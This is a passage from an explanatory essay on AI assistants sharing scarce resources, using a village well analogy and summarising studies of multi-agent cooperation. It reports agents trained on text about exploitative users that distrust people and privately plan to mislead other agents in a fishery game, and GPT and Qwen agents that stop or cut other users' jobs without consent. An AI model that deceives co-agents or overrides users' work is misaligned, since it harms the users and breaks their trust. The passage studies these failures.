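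At the well, an assistant that maximised total water would be easy to exploit. If the neighbour overdraws every day, holding back gives the neighbour 5 litres and the household none, while overdrawing gives each of them 1 litre. The assistant would keep holding back, leaving its own household without water for as long as the neighbour overdrew.

The penalty protects a considerate neighbour and leaves the household free to defend itself. But the assistant will still overdraw if the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose it values the household's water and loses 3 for overdrawing on a neighbour who held back. Normally, holding back is worth 3 and overdrawing is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so it holds back. If a drought doubles the value of every litre, holding back is worth 6 and overdrawing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so it overdraws just when the neighbour needs the water most. A larger penalty would prevent this,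 but the designers would have to foresee how bad a drought could get.

The designers would also have to decide what counts as overdrawing, and the villagers may not accept their right to do so. This objection is much weaker if the villagers negotiate the rule themselves and the designers only write it down.

### Picking up expectations along with values

An assistant can have good aims and still treat people badly if it expects the worst of them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested in *Social Priors* whether language models pick up such expectations from their training text. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI. The sets of documents covered the same tasks, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

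The models then played the trust game as trustors, each with $10 to send or keep. The researchers showed them a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. In one version a person decided how much to return, and in another a random device with the same record set the amount.

| Model's training documents | Sent to a person | Sent to a random device |
|---|---|---|
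| Users mostly help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Users mostly exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The model trained on text about exploitative users risked its money on the device but not on a person. OLMo, a second open model, showed a weaker version of the pattern. After the same training, it sent $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to the person, but the copy trained on text about helpful users sent the device more.

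The models' predictions don't explain all of the difference. After ten exchanges in which an AI user had returned plenty, both versions of Qwen predicted they would get back about $15 if they sent the full $10. Yet the version trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and the other sent about $8.60. The first also gave less on average to an AI user in a dictator game, where the recipient could return nothing, although this varied between training runs. Reading about what people are like seems to have changed both what the models predicted and how they treated people.

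Kumar and colleagues also had five agents fish from a shared lake. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit. The agents could therefore catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. Groups of untrained agents all lasted the full 12 months. When one agent trained on text about exploitative users joined four untrained ones, none of the 15 groups lasted, and the average group survived 3.7 months. The newcomer caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it made private plans to mislead the others. When the newcomer was instead trained on text about helpful users, 14 of the 15 groups lasted.

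When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' picture of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. An assistant that learned from people who had spent years suspecting each other at one well might be just as suspicious in a village where people trust each other.

An expectation about what others will do can also cause harm without any training. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads and added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted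 in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road.

### When every household has an assistant

So far only one household has had an assistant. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) distinguishes problems of control, where an agent doesn't act on its user's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where agents fail to work well together. Learning each household's values perfectly would help only with control. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can still produce unsafe results when they share a finite resource, and that designers should therefore study the institutions around the agents.

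*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the problem in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In the computing scenarios, a team of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when the agents could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. A single agent achieved 64%.

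Much of this had little to do with greed. As teams running on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In scenarios where assistants arranged a group meal or trip, one user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often not received it when it ordered. An observer who saw only the outcome could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent didn't care about the request.

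GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. A machine that aimed only for the highest total might therefore learn to override people, even if every user would object to being overridden.

Simple rules helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed with Claude Opus 5, 46% succeeded on a plain second attempt, and 73% succeeded with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues propose training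 one agent to cooperate and letting the behaviour spread to untrained agents as they interact. This may not always work, because four cooperative agents in Kumar and colleagues' fishery failed to restrain a single exploitative one.

The village could require every assistant to read its neighbours' messages before pumping water, or it could have one assistant run the well for everyone. A shared assistant would avoid many coordination failures, but it would have to decide whose garden goes dry in a bad summer. It could not settle that by learning any one household's values, so the villagers would still have to agree on how to divide the water.
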